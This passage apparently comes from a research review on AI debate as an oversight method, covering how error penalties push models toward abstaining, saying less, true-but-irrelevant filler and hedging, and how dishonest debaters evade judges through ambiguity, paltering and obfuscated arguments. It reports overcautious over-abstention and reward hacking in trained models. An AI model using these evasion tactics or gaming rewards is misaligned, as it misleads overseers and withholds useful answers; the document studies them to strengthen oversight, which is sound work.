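About 57% of the receivers were sceptical and hardly ever took a vague message at face value. The rest often guessed the midpoint of the range, as if the sender had chosen the range without any motive. When receivers saw a range or silence, they guessed on average 25% of the way up from the lowest possible number, while the true average was 13%. Everyone understood the exact messages.

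According to the theory behind the experiment, if every receiver guessed the midpoint of the sender's range and senders took full advantage of this trust, the receivers' squared error would be only 21% lower than if they had heard nothing. If senders had to be exact or silent, the same trusting receivers' error would be 50% lower than if they had heard nothing. Fully sceptical receivers would have no error, even when senders used ranges.

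Requiring exact messages reduced the share of rounds in which senders revealed something to 51.5%, from 75% when they could use ranges. Even so, the trusting receivers' average mistake shrank by about a quarter of a point. Sceptical receivers did slightly worse, but that difference was not statistically significant. The improvement across all receivers was small and also not significant. It became clear only when the researchers excluded the 30% of rounds in which senders had not behaved as the theory predicts. They chose to do this after seeing the data, so the overall benefit is less certain than the benefit to trusting receivers.

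Receivers grew less trusting with experience, though they were still too trusting at the end. In the version with ranges, their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. But they learned by seeing the true number after every round, and a judge in a real debate gets no such feedback on questions that nobody can check. The obvious substitute is to train judges on questions with known answers and hope that their scepticism carries over to the others.

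*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simpler game and also found that senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback, while senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. This is awkward for debate, because training gives the debaters a lot of practice at predicting the judge.

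Other experiments are more encouraging. Deversi and colleagues mention several older studies in which speakers revealed everything after enough repetition, although this may be because several receivers were bidding against one another. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Li and Schipper in which people took turns as sender and receiver, and both sides reasoned well about each other's motives. Perhaps writing evasive messages makes people better at spotting them. If so, it might help to have human judges play the debater for a while.

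Outside the laboratory, full disclosure often doesn't happen. Deversi and colleagues cite research showing that makers of fatty salad dressings didn't volunteer the fat content, and that film studios avoid showing weak films to critics before release. These companies would have gained nothing by keeping quiet if customers had assumed the worst.

Investors seem to be more suspicious, but slow to react. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023), a trade press article, describes an analysis of more than 60,000 transcripts of American companies' earnings calls. The more managers relied on hopeful statements about the future, such as a belief that revenue growth would accelerate, the worse investors reacted, though with a delay. Managers may use more of this language when the business is already in trouble, so some of the reaction could be to bad news that came out later. A debate judge usually has to decide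 before any later news arrives.

### Choosing vagueness over lies

Senders in the Munich experiment could not lie, but Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, let people choose between lying and being vague. Each pair had a leader, who knew whether the value of a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and a follower, who didn't. At the intermediate value, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. If only one contributed, that player earned 30 and the other earned 100. The leader wanted the follower to contribute, so the leader had a reason to hide an intermediate value.

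In one version of the experiment, leaders had to name a single value. In another, they could also name several or send a blank message. Thirty-two people played each version for 21 rounds. When the true value was intermediate, leaders who had to name a single value gave a false one about 72% of the time. When they could also be vague, this fell to about 32%, and about 40% of messages were vague. Leaders weren't fined for lying, so a dislike of lying seems to have been enough to make them switch to vague messages.

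A vague message should have made followers suspect that the value was intermediate. When the value was high, leaders usually said so, and only about 19% of their messages were vague. By Bayes' rule, a follower who thought the intermediate and high values equally likely should have put the chance of the intermediate value at about 68% after a vague message. Followers don't seem to have made this inference. At the intermediate value, they contributed in 65% of rounds when messages could be vague and in 60% when there were no messages at all, a difference that could easily be chance. In the published version of the study, Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) likewise conclude that followers did not seem to realise what leaders were hiding with vague messages.

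Followers needed to study the wording less than a debate judge would, because they could also see whether the leader had contributed. Many copied the leader. The pairs earned more in total when the follower contributed at the intermediate value, so the followers' trust had some benefits that a judge's trust wouldn't have in a debate.

*Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, a 2017 article by Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner, is even more relevant to lie penalties because it studies explicit sanctions. In the experiment, an informed sender reported to a receiver. Sanctions for lying made senders more truthful when they could only tell the truth or lie. When senders could also pretend not to know, the sanctions no longer made them more truthful, and most of the lying turned into false claims of ignorance.

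This is good evidence that people respond to a lie penalty by evading, but weaker evidence about debaters, because the senders had no opponent to challenge a claim of ignorance. It also concerns dishonest senders switching from one kind of deception to another, whereas a judge loses most when honest debaters stop being precise. But if liars start pleading ignorance, the judge also has less reason to believe an honest debater who says it doesn't know.

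People can also miss an evasion completely. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Todd Rogers and Michael Norton showed people recordings of a speaker answering questions. When the speaker answered a similar question instead of the one asked, listeners often failed to notice and thought no worse of the speaker. They did notice when the answer was about something wildly different. They also rated a speaker who dodged smoothly more highly than one who answered the actual question hesitantly.

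Rogers and Norton explain this by saying that people usually listen to decide whether they like or trust a speaker, and only secondarily to check whether the answer fits the question. Listeners caught more dodges when the researchers told them to look out for relevance, and also when the question stayed on the screen during the answer. Debate designers could easily copy the second measure by displaying each question beside its answer. A judge can already look back through a transcript, so the improvement might be smaller than it was for people watching a video. Displaying the question also wouldn't help much with a vague claim that does address it.

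### Language models as judges

The evidence on language models is thinner. The most relevant result comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which tested how models grade answers containing phrases that express certainty or doubt. The models, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down both kinds of answer, especially those expressing doubt. The wording affected the grades separately from whether the answer was correct.

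The disclosure argument requires scepticism, but this kind has the wrong target. A judge that marks down phrases like "I am about 70% confident" will penalise honest hedges along with over-hedged claims. It may also miss a vague claim that contains no expression of doubt, such as "The login page does not handle input safely." A debater trained against such a judge would have reason to drop its hedges, honest or not, and make confident claims that commit it to very little. Grading single answers is a different task from judging a debate, though, where an opponent might persuade the judge to correct either mistake. The models in that paper are also well behind the current ones.

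*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared human and AI judges using newer models and full debates, but it didn't vary how precise or hedged the claims were. The experimenters tried to keep vagueness out by requiring each debater to argue consistently from a general position. They expected that two debaters trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards saying the same thing in different words. They didn't run the debates without this requirement, so the size of the problem is unknown.

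The comparison does offer evidence on how well judges revise a mistaken belief, which is a large part of a sceptical judge's job. The people in the study were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They got no such benefit from a single AI expert arguing for one answer, so the second debater seems to have been important.

AI judges varied much more. The experimenters instructed some of them to start from a false general belief about the topic. With that instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Debate also lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model given no such belief, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The instructions may have made these results harder to interpret, since the models had to argue from an assigned viewpoint but also abandon it if the debate gave them good reason.

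A judge that becomes less accurate after reading two direct arguments probably can't work out what a debater's vagueness implies, because that requires reasoning about what the debater chose to leave out and why. Nobody appears to have tested this in a debate. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving the same judge precise, vague and honestly hedged versions of the same arguments and comparing its verdicts with those implied by Bayes' rule.

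The human results also suggest a way to limit the damage when a judge learns very little from a debate. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3% of judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. If vague debates leave judges less confident, a developer could discard low-confidence verdicts instead of rewarding a debater for a verdict that was close to a guess. This would leave less training signal. With the threshold at 85, accuracy was 75.0% but only 27.6% of the judgments remained.

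## What language models do when training penalises errors

The closest evidence on AI systems comes from single models answering questions, with no opponent or judge. Researchers have trained these models with penalties for wrong answers and measured what they then say. A model can lower its penalties in at least four ways without learning anything new. It can abstain by saying "I don't know", say less so that fewer of its claims can be wrong, fill its answer with true statements that don't bear on the question, or over-hedge. Most of the evidence is about the first three, and there is very little on over-hedging.

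### Abstaining

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report the clearest results on abstention in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They rewarded a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, and trained a separate copy for each value of λ.

Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being correct. Answering then earns, on average,

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

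p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, a model that maximises its reward answers only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 67% when λ is 2, 83% when it is 5, 91% when it is 10 and 95% when it is 20. These thresholds follow from the earlier penalty inequality if the checker is perfect and the safe alternative is worth nothing.

The main experiment used logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. The solver has to work out who is who from what the islanders say about each other. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 of these puzzles, about a third of them hard.

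With no penalty, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With the penalty λ at 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With λ at 10, errors fell below 1%, but the model went through a phase around step 80 when it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. That rate fell back to 10% by step 300. With λ at 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

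The threshold doesn't explain that last result. When Mohamadi and colleagues rescored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20 points per error, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while abstaining on everything scores 0. The same small model could therefore have scored much higher under the heavier penalty, but training didn't achieve this. One possible cause is a second penalty, of half λ, for badly formatted or overlong responses. Before training, the model ran out of space on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. At λ = 20, it lost 10 points for each of these failures, which it could avoid by quickly answering "I don't know".

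A reproduction study by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a similar sensitivity to the details of training. They retrained models with five published methods for making answers more accurate. One method, KnowRL, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining, which puts the threshold for answering at 67%, the same as λ = 2. In four of their five KnowRL runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. The fifth run used a lower learning rate and some supervised training beforehand, and its model declined only 0.2%, although it would have scored higher by declining everything. The penalty inequality assumes that a debater has found its best policy. These runs suggest that training can instead produce a model that declines too often or too rarely, so a penalty that satisfies the inequality could still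 teach a debater to make almost no claims.

The study also shows that a model's headline score can rise while it gives fewer correct answers. On 500 short factual questions, the model released by KnowRL's developers scored 5.71%, up from 2.00% for the model they started from. But the score excluded declined questions, and the new model declined 93% of the 500. It answered two correctly, compared with nine for the original model.

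Mohamadi and colleagues repeated their experiment on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B.

| Penalty λ | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Raising the penalty from zero to λ = 1 removed 5.2 wrong answers per hundred problems and lost only 0.9 correct ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed 2.5 wrong answers and lost 19 correct ones, or nearly eight for every error avoided. That is a reasonable trade if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is what λ = 10 is supposed to represent. A lie penalty in debate is different because the developer chooses its size to deter lying, so it could be far larger than the harm an honest mistake does to the judge.

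Mohamadi and colleagues also looked at how the model trained without a penalty did on the problems that the penalised models usually declined. It solved 34% of those the λ = 1 model declined, compared with 88.5% of all the problems, so the λ = 1 model was mostly declining problems it would have got wrong. But the unpenalised model solved 75% of those the λ = 10 model declined, which suggests that the larger penalty was mainly suppressing answers that would have been correct.

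Under the same penalties, models answered a smaller share of harder questions. On multiple-choice medical questions, a model trained without a penalty was right half the time. A model trained with λ = 5 answered 7% of them, and one trained with λ = 10 answered fewer than 1%. On MATH, the λ = 10 model answered about two-thirds of the problems. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the useful range of penalties narrows as honest debaters become less sure.

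The wording of an abstention was a poor guide to whether it was justified. Among 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles, 59% cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and only 14% described reasoning that had reached a dead end. The wording was similar whether the model was avoiding an error or giving up on a puzzle that less heavily penalised models often solved. Asking again was more useful, and when the λ = 1 model had up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping at its first answer, its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%.

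### Announcing a penalty and training on one

In all these experiments, training with the penalty changed the model's weights. Simply telling a model about a penalty does much less. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points, a correct one would earn 1, and "I don't know" would score 0. On school mathematics problems, the models almost never abstained. On 1,273 medical questions, none of them abstained at any penalty.

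Some models were exceptions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of these with no stated penalty and on 20.8% when an error cost 100 points. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Even so, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, and these models were far less accurate than that on GPQA.

Those models are now old, but some newer ones behaved the same way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models kept answering nearly every question. Their stated confidence did carry some information about when they were likely to be wrong, because applying the threshold to it, instead of following the models' own decisions, improved their scores. On very hard questions with penalties of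 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's normalised score from −0.54 to −0.09, still below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

A prompt can make a model abstain often without making it respond to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better. Moon describes earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

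Mohamadi and colleagues' most direct comparison between stating a penalty and training with it used their medical model. Before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%. Training with those penalties produced one model that abstained on 46% of the questions and another on 93%.

They also trained a single mathematics model on a mixture of penalties, stating the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty.

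An experiment in which off-the-shelf debaters are merely told about a lie penalty could therefore be falsely reassuring. The debaters might behave as they did before, but become evasive once they were trained with the same penalty.

### Saying less

A model asked for a short answer can do little except give it or withhold it. A debater makes many claims in a speech and can drop some of them. The nearest evidence comes from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained two small models to write long answers. Another model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with reference texts. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the texts supported every claim, and 0 otherwise.

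The table shows results before and after training for the version in which the models also had to summarise their reasoning for the checker. The last column gives the number of claims per answer multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Model and type of question | Answers with no incorrect claim | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, about a supplied document | 47% → 79% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
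| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5% → 44% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, general topics | 38% → 73% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| MiMo-7B, about a supplied document | 35% → 79% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1% → 10% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, general topics | 32% → 52% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |

Accuracy rose and answers got shorter in all six comparisons. In five of them, the answers also contained fewer correct claims than before. The exception was Qwen3-4B on biographies, where more than 70% of its original claims had been wrong.

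Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from abstention. An answer with no claims counts as fully correct under this scoring, and the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography questions. Refusals could therefore account for most of its rise in accuracy from 5% to 44%.

The answers got shorter because an answer with fewer claims is more likely to be free of errors. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, a one-claim answer is error-free 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer only 60% of the time. The reward deducted at most 0.2 for answers with little detail. Even with the full deduction, the one-claim answer would receive 0.75 on average, compared with 0.60 for the ten-claim answer.

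Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. They say the models learned to avoid errors by giving answers that were too brief or uninformative. They tried two other remedies. The first gave a point when a judge model rated the new answer more informative than the untrained model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, which made the answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy of all the versions they compared.

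### True but irrelevant claims

When a reward counts true claims, a model can also raise its score by changing the subject. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could "provide more information on immigration law". It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both accuracy and detail.

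Their reward starts with a measure of precision, F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support. The reward can also include terms for detail and relevance. The detail term grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and the model receives the relevance term if a judge model prefers its answer to the untrained model's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, with different combinations of these terms. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

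| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
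| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims and cut unsupported ones by more than half without shortening the answers, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse. Adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims further, while the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had padded them with general facts that had little to do with the question. The relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50%, but weighting detail more heavily lowered it again.

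The answers probably got longer because of the extra 1 in the formula. A single true claim earns 1/2, while fifty true claims earn 50/51. One unsupported claim among ten also lowers the precision score only from 0.91 to 0.82. The models trained by Wang, Yang and colleagues would have lost the whole point for that claim, and their answers contained less information. Together, the two studies fit the idea that harsher penalties lead to less informative answers, but they differ in their models, questions and checkers, so the size of the penalty may not explain the difference.

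The reproduction study casts some doubt on the relevance reward as a remedy. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with Chen and colleagues' method and counted filler claims, their term for true claims that do not address the question. About 36% of the model's biographies contained at least one. The reward rose with the number of filler claims even when it included the relevance term, because that term is worth at most 0.1, while the precision term can approach 1.

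Their examples resemble the Leon Wildes answer. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. If the model had stopped after saying it had no information, it would have made no checkable claims and scored zero on that term. In another case, a model that knew nothing about the person it was asked about explained the origins of their first name and surname, and scored 0.75.

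It is less clear that training with this reward makes filler more common. In biographies, Amatya and colleagues' relevance filter removed 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0 supported claims per answer, and 1.1 of the trained model's 10.1. On more general questions, it removed 4.0 of 19.9 for the untrained model and 4.4 of 17.6 for the trained one. So the untrained model already produced filler at a similar rate, and the reward did not discourage it. The filter also overcounts filler, since two human annotators agreed with it only 55% of the time when it marked a claim irrelevant.

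The retrained model also had only about a tenth of the original training, which might have been too little for it to learn to exploit the reward or to benefit from the relevance term. The higher win rate in the original experiment is still evidence that the term helps. But a judge that compares whole answers can prefer one that contains a fair amount of filler, so a win rate above 50% doesn't show that the problem is solved.

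### Over-hedging

None of these experiments measured whether penalties make models over-hedge. In the mathematics and medical experiments, the model had to give a definite answer or abstain, so it could not avoid a penalty by hedging.

The experiments with long answers allowed hedging, but they counted claims without checking whether each qualifier matched what the model believed. A model could therefore weaken every claim without changing the count. The checker used by Wang, Yang and colleagues treated opinions and disclaimers as sentences that needed no support, so a model could add as many as it liked without risking its reward. It is unknown whether the models did this. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest training models to use a firm tone when confident and a tentative one when unsure, which would need a reward that can measure confidence reliably.

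### What changes for a debater

A debater that says nothing will usually lose, which makes abstaining less attractive than it was for these models. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, work out the threshold when declining an answerable question has a cost C. Answering is then worthwhile if p − λ(1 − p) is at least −C, which gives

p ≥ (λ − C) / (1 + λ)

If a correct answer wins the debate and scores +1, a wrong one scores −10 in total, and silence guarantees a loss and scores −1, then C is 1 and the threshold falls from 91% to 82%. A debater should speak up more readily than a lone model facing the same penalty, but should still stay silent if it is only 70% sure.

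That calculation assumes the opponent makes a claim. If both debaters abstain, the judge still has to pick a winner, and each debater can expect to win half the time. A debater then loses nothing on average by abstaining, and the threshold returns to 91%. A collapse like the one at λ = 20 could therefore sustain itself in a debate once both sides had stopped making definite claims.

Debaters might also abstain less because nobody offers them the option. Moon's models abstained far more often when the prompt told them how. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one model on prompts half of which included an instruction to admit ignorance. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model stopped refusing unanswerable questions altogether. In a debate without an explicit way to abstain, penalties for errors might lead to vague wording instead.

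The incentive to say less is probably stronger in debate. Under the OpenAI rule, one exposed lie loses the debate, much as one unsupported claim could cancel the reward for a long answer. An opponent adds to this incentive by looking for the weakest claim, but can also tell the judge what a case with few claims leaves out. Filler should be easier to deal with, because an opponent can point out that a fact about garden designers in general gives the judge no information about Diego Suarez. However, the filler and the reply to it would both use up part of a limited debate.

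These studies also can't show how far a heavy penalty would silence each side of a debate, which is the comparison that matters most to a judge, because they test single models. The model given a light penalty on MATH gave up many more wrong answers than correct ones, which looks encouraging, but it was free to choose its answer and declined when it was unsure. A debater may have to defend an answer it knows is wrong, against an opponent who may be only 70% sure of the right one.

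## Evasion in AI debates and rules that make debaters commit

Unlike the single-model experiments, OpenAI's debates between people in 2019 and 2020 had an opponent and a judge. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other had to defend a worse answer and could use any trick. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that confuse most people but need little mathematics. In one puzzle, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters had studied the puzzles, so they understood them far better than the judges.

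The first debates had few rules. The two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Dishonest debaters often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too poorly specified to answer. They then asked a question of their own to regain control of the discussion. Judges lost track of which objections still needed a reply, and both sides tended to repeat their most persuasive argument in slightly different words. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes of reading.

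These debaters faced no separate penalty for false statements, and a lie hurt them only if it lost them the verdict. Evasion therefore has causes besides fear of a penalty. A debater on the wrong side has few precise, true claims that support its answer, and a precise false claim gives the opponent something to refute, so vagueness can help it win even when L is zero. An experiment that found evasion under a heavy penalty would need a comparison group with no penalty to show that the penalty caused it. The OpenAI debates also can't show whether penalties make honest debaters hold back claims, because the honest side was instructed to argue honestly.

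### Rounds that narrow to one claim

The team's main remedy for evasiveness, according to Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), was to give the debate a fixed structure. A round works roughly like this:

1. Both debaters state an answer at the same time, each with a few short claims in support.
2. Each reads the other's claims and writes objections, again at the same time.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own claims.
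4. The debaters or the protocol select one disputed claim and its objection, which become the whole subject of the next round.
5. When no objection is in dispute, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides who is right about the last pair. That decision settles the entire debate.

The next round covers only the disputed claim, so a debater can no longer answer a question about one claim by talking about another. Both debaters also write at the same time, so neither can set the terms of the discussion first. In the free debates, a dishonest debater who spoke first could break the problem down in a misleading way and leave the honest debater criticising that breakdown instead of presenting a case.

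The structure creates new problems, including looping. If the protocol picks at random which debater chooses the next claim, a dishonest debater can keep steering the debate back to the same question so that it never reaches a claim the judge understands. The team addressed this by deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing. If neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends. The deduction must stay small, or an honest debater may decide that a minor error isn't worth pursuing.

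A second problem is that a debater can mislead with claims that are all true. Suppose the debater defending the login page writes that the code passed last year's review, that thousands of sites use the same database library, and that no customer has reported a theft. None of this rules out a flaw on line 42, but the manager may take it as proof of safety. The opponent has no false claim to select. For this case, Barnes and Christiano describe a side debate. Every round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given all the claims made in that round. The opponent can choose that question for the next round and argue that a page could fit all three descriptions and still have the flaw.

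The side debate covers paltering, which a lie penalty misses. But it also requires the judge to weigh a set of claims together, which the debate structure was supposed to make unnecessary. The side debate probably works best when the misleading implication depends on one gap that the opponent can state briefly.

The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because they found truth too ambiguous to serve as a rule. Their example was "The King of France is bald", a sentence about a country with no king. Judges instead decided which of two answers to a question was better. That works for reaching a verdict, but a lie penalty requires someone to declare a particular statement false, so a developer who added one would face the same ambiguity again.

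### One phrase with two meanings

Narrowing the debate also made ambiguity worse. Debaters had about 250 characters to explain concepts unfamiliar to the judge, and each round dropped some of the context that had made earlier wording clear.

The team's simplest example is about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater says there are five, and supports this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first claim counts 2, 3 and 5. The second is true only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

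| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in that range? | Do the two counts add up to the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, they count 5 twice |
| Excludes 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. But the opponent has to choose which part to challenge, and the debater can then choose whichever meaning protects that part. The debater can say that the range includes 5 if the opponent disputes the count, and that it doesn't if the opponent disputes the addition. In general, the debater uses a phrase with one meaning that is true but doesn't support the answer and another that supports the answer but is false.

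When a claim has two readings, the opponent can ask which one the debater meant. Ambiguity was harder to resolve in the physics puzzles. In a debate about an iceberg with an air pocket, one side relied on "the displacement due to the iceberg". The phrase could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together. It could also mean either the space the ice takes up below the waterline or the amount of water its weight pushes aside. The dishonest debater was arguing that a full tub would overflow when the air escaped, which required the displacement of the whole iceberg to increase. When challenged, the debater defended only the claim about the ice, whose displacement does increase. An honest debater could point out the switch, but the explanation took up much of a short reply, and judges often failed to follow it.

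The team decided against making debaters lose for using an ambiguous phrase, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too. They based this on practical experience and a theoretical argument. Suppose the debate is about a long computation, and writing out the computer's memory at any one moment would take more text than the judge can read in the whole debate. Both sides can only describe the contents of the memory, and any description short enough to read will fit many different contents.

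This causes little trouble in the first round. Both sides know the exact starting state, and the dishonest debater has claimed a particular wrong final state. The opponent can work out the halfway state that a correct first half would produce, and the one needed to reach the claimed final state. These differ in at least one bit, so the opponent asks the debater for that bit, and the answer shows which half contains the error. After two rounds, however, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be known only by description. So many exact states could fit each description that no practical number of questions will locate the error. An honest debater defending a true claim about the same computation would have to use equally loose descriptions, so a fixed penalty for ambiguity would penalize both debaters.

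### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination is meant to remove the benefit of ambiguity without penalizing ambiguity. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. The opponent uses the answer to decide which part of the argument to challenge, and can quote the answer to the judge if the debater later contradicts it. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses the judge's time only when someone quotes from it.

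In the prime-number debate, the opponent asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" with mathematical symbols. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The opponent then disputes the claim that there are two primes in that range, and wins because there is only one. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have disputed the addition.

The same method solves the computation example in theory. The opponent can ask a copy from the start of the debate about any bit at any step, so the copy's most likely answers serve as a complete record of the computation that nobody has to write out. If the debater later departs from that record, the opponent can ask fresh copies about the same bit until one contradicts the debater. The team proved that cross-examination extends debate beyond what a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, to problems whose solutions are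 far too long to write out, as long as each step is easy to check. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and know everything the other knows.

A copy might also refuse to commit, replying that the question is badly framed or that neither of the offered meanings is right. The team hoped the opponent could rephrase the question to address the complaint and, if that failed, show the judge that the debater was being unhelpful.

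They also argued more generally that a debater can't build a case without making specific claims. If the opponent asks whether claim C is true and gets a non-committal answer, the opponent can quote that answer whenever the debater relies on C. So a debater who won't commit to a claim can't effectively use it in its case. This is gentler on honest debaters than a penalty, because one who doesn't know whether C is true loses only an argument it shouldn't have been making.

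The team admitted that the argument might fail if a debater is so evasive that it never says anything specific enough for the opponent to attack or prove inconsistent. They thought some dishonest strategy might defeat cross-examination, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

The argument also depends on the debater having a case to build. A debater that only has to criticise may not need C, or any other specific claim, if general doubts are enough to win. For the argument to hold, the judge must also notice when a debater relies on something it refused to affirm, and the listeners in Rogers and Norton's experiments often missed a much simpler kind of dodge.

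Cross-examination can also catch honest debaters in contradictions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of an honest model may answer an obscure question differently. If any contradiction loses the debate, the opponent has a reason to ask obscure questions until one appears. The judge then has to decide which contradictions matter, and the opponent will argue that this one does. The team also suspected that training with cross-examination would create a game with no stable solution, because a debater gains by being predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to the other side.

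The team's trials only approximated cross-examination, because nobody can save a copy of a person. When a debater gave an answer that the other side hadn't expected, the two went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This relied on both sides acting in good faith. The team reported that cross-examination seemed to help, but gave no figures for accuracy with and without it.

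### Committing to a bad argument

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could obey all these rules and still avoid losing by making an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptography challenge. It is not prime, but finding its factors is far beyond both debaters. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below a certain value X and none above it. Both claims are precise and at least one is false, but the honest debater can't tell which to challenge.

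Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build a similar argument for every physics question they had studied, and those arguments were much harder to distinguish from honest ones. The debater starts from the answer it has to defend and looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. It asserts that claim, then supports it in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either arrived at something true or collected enough plausible false claims to defend almost anything.

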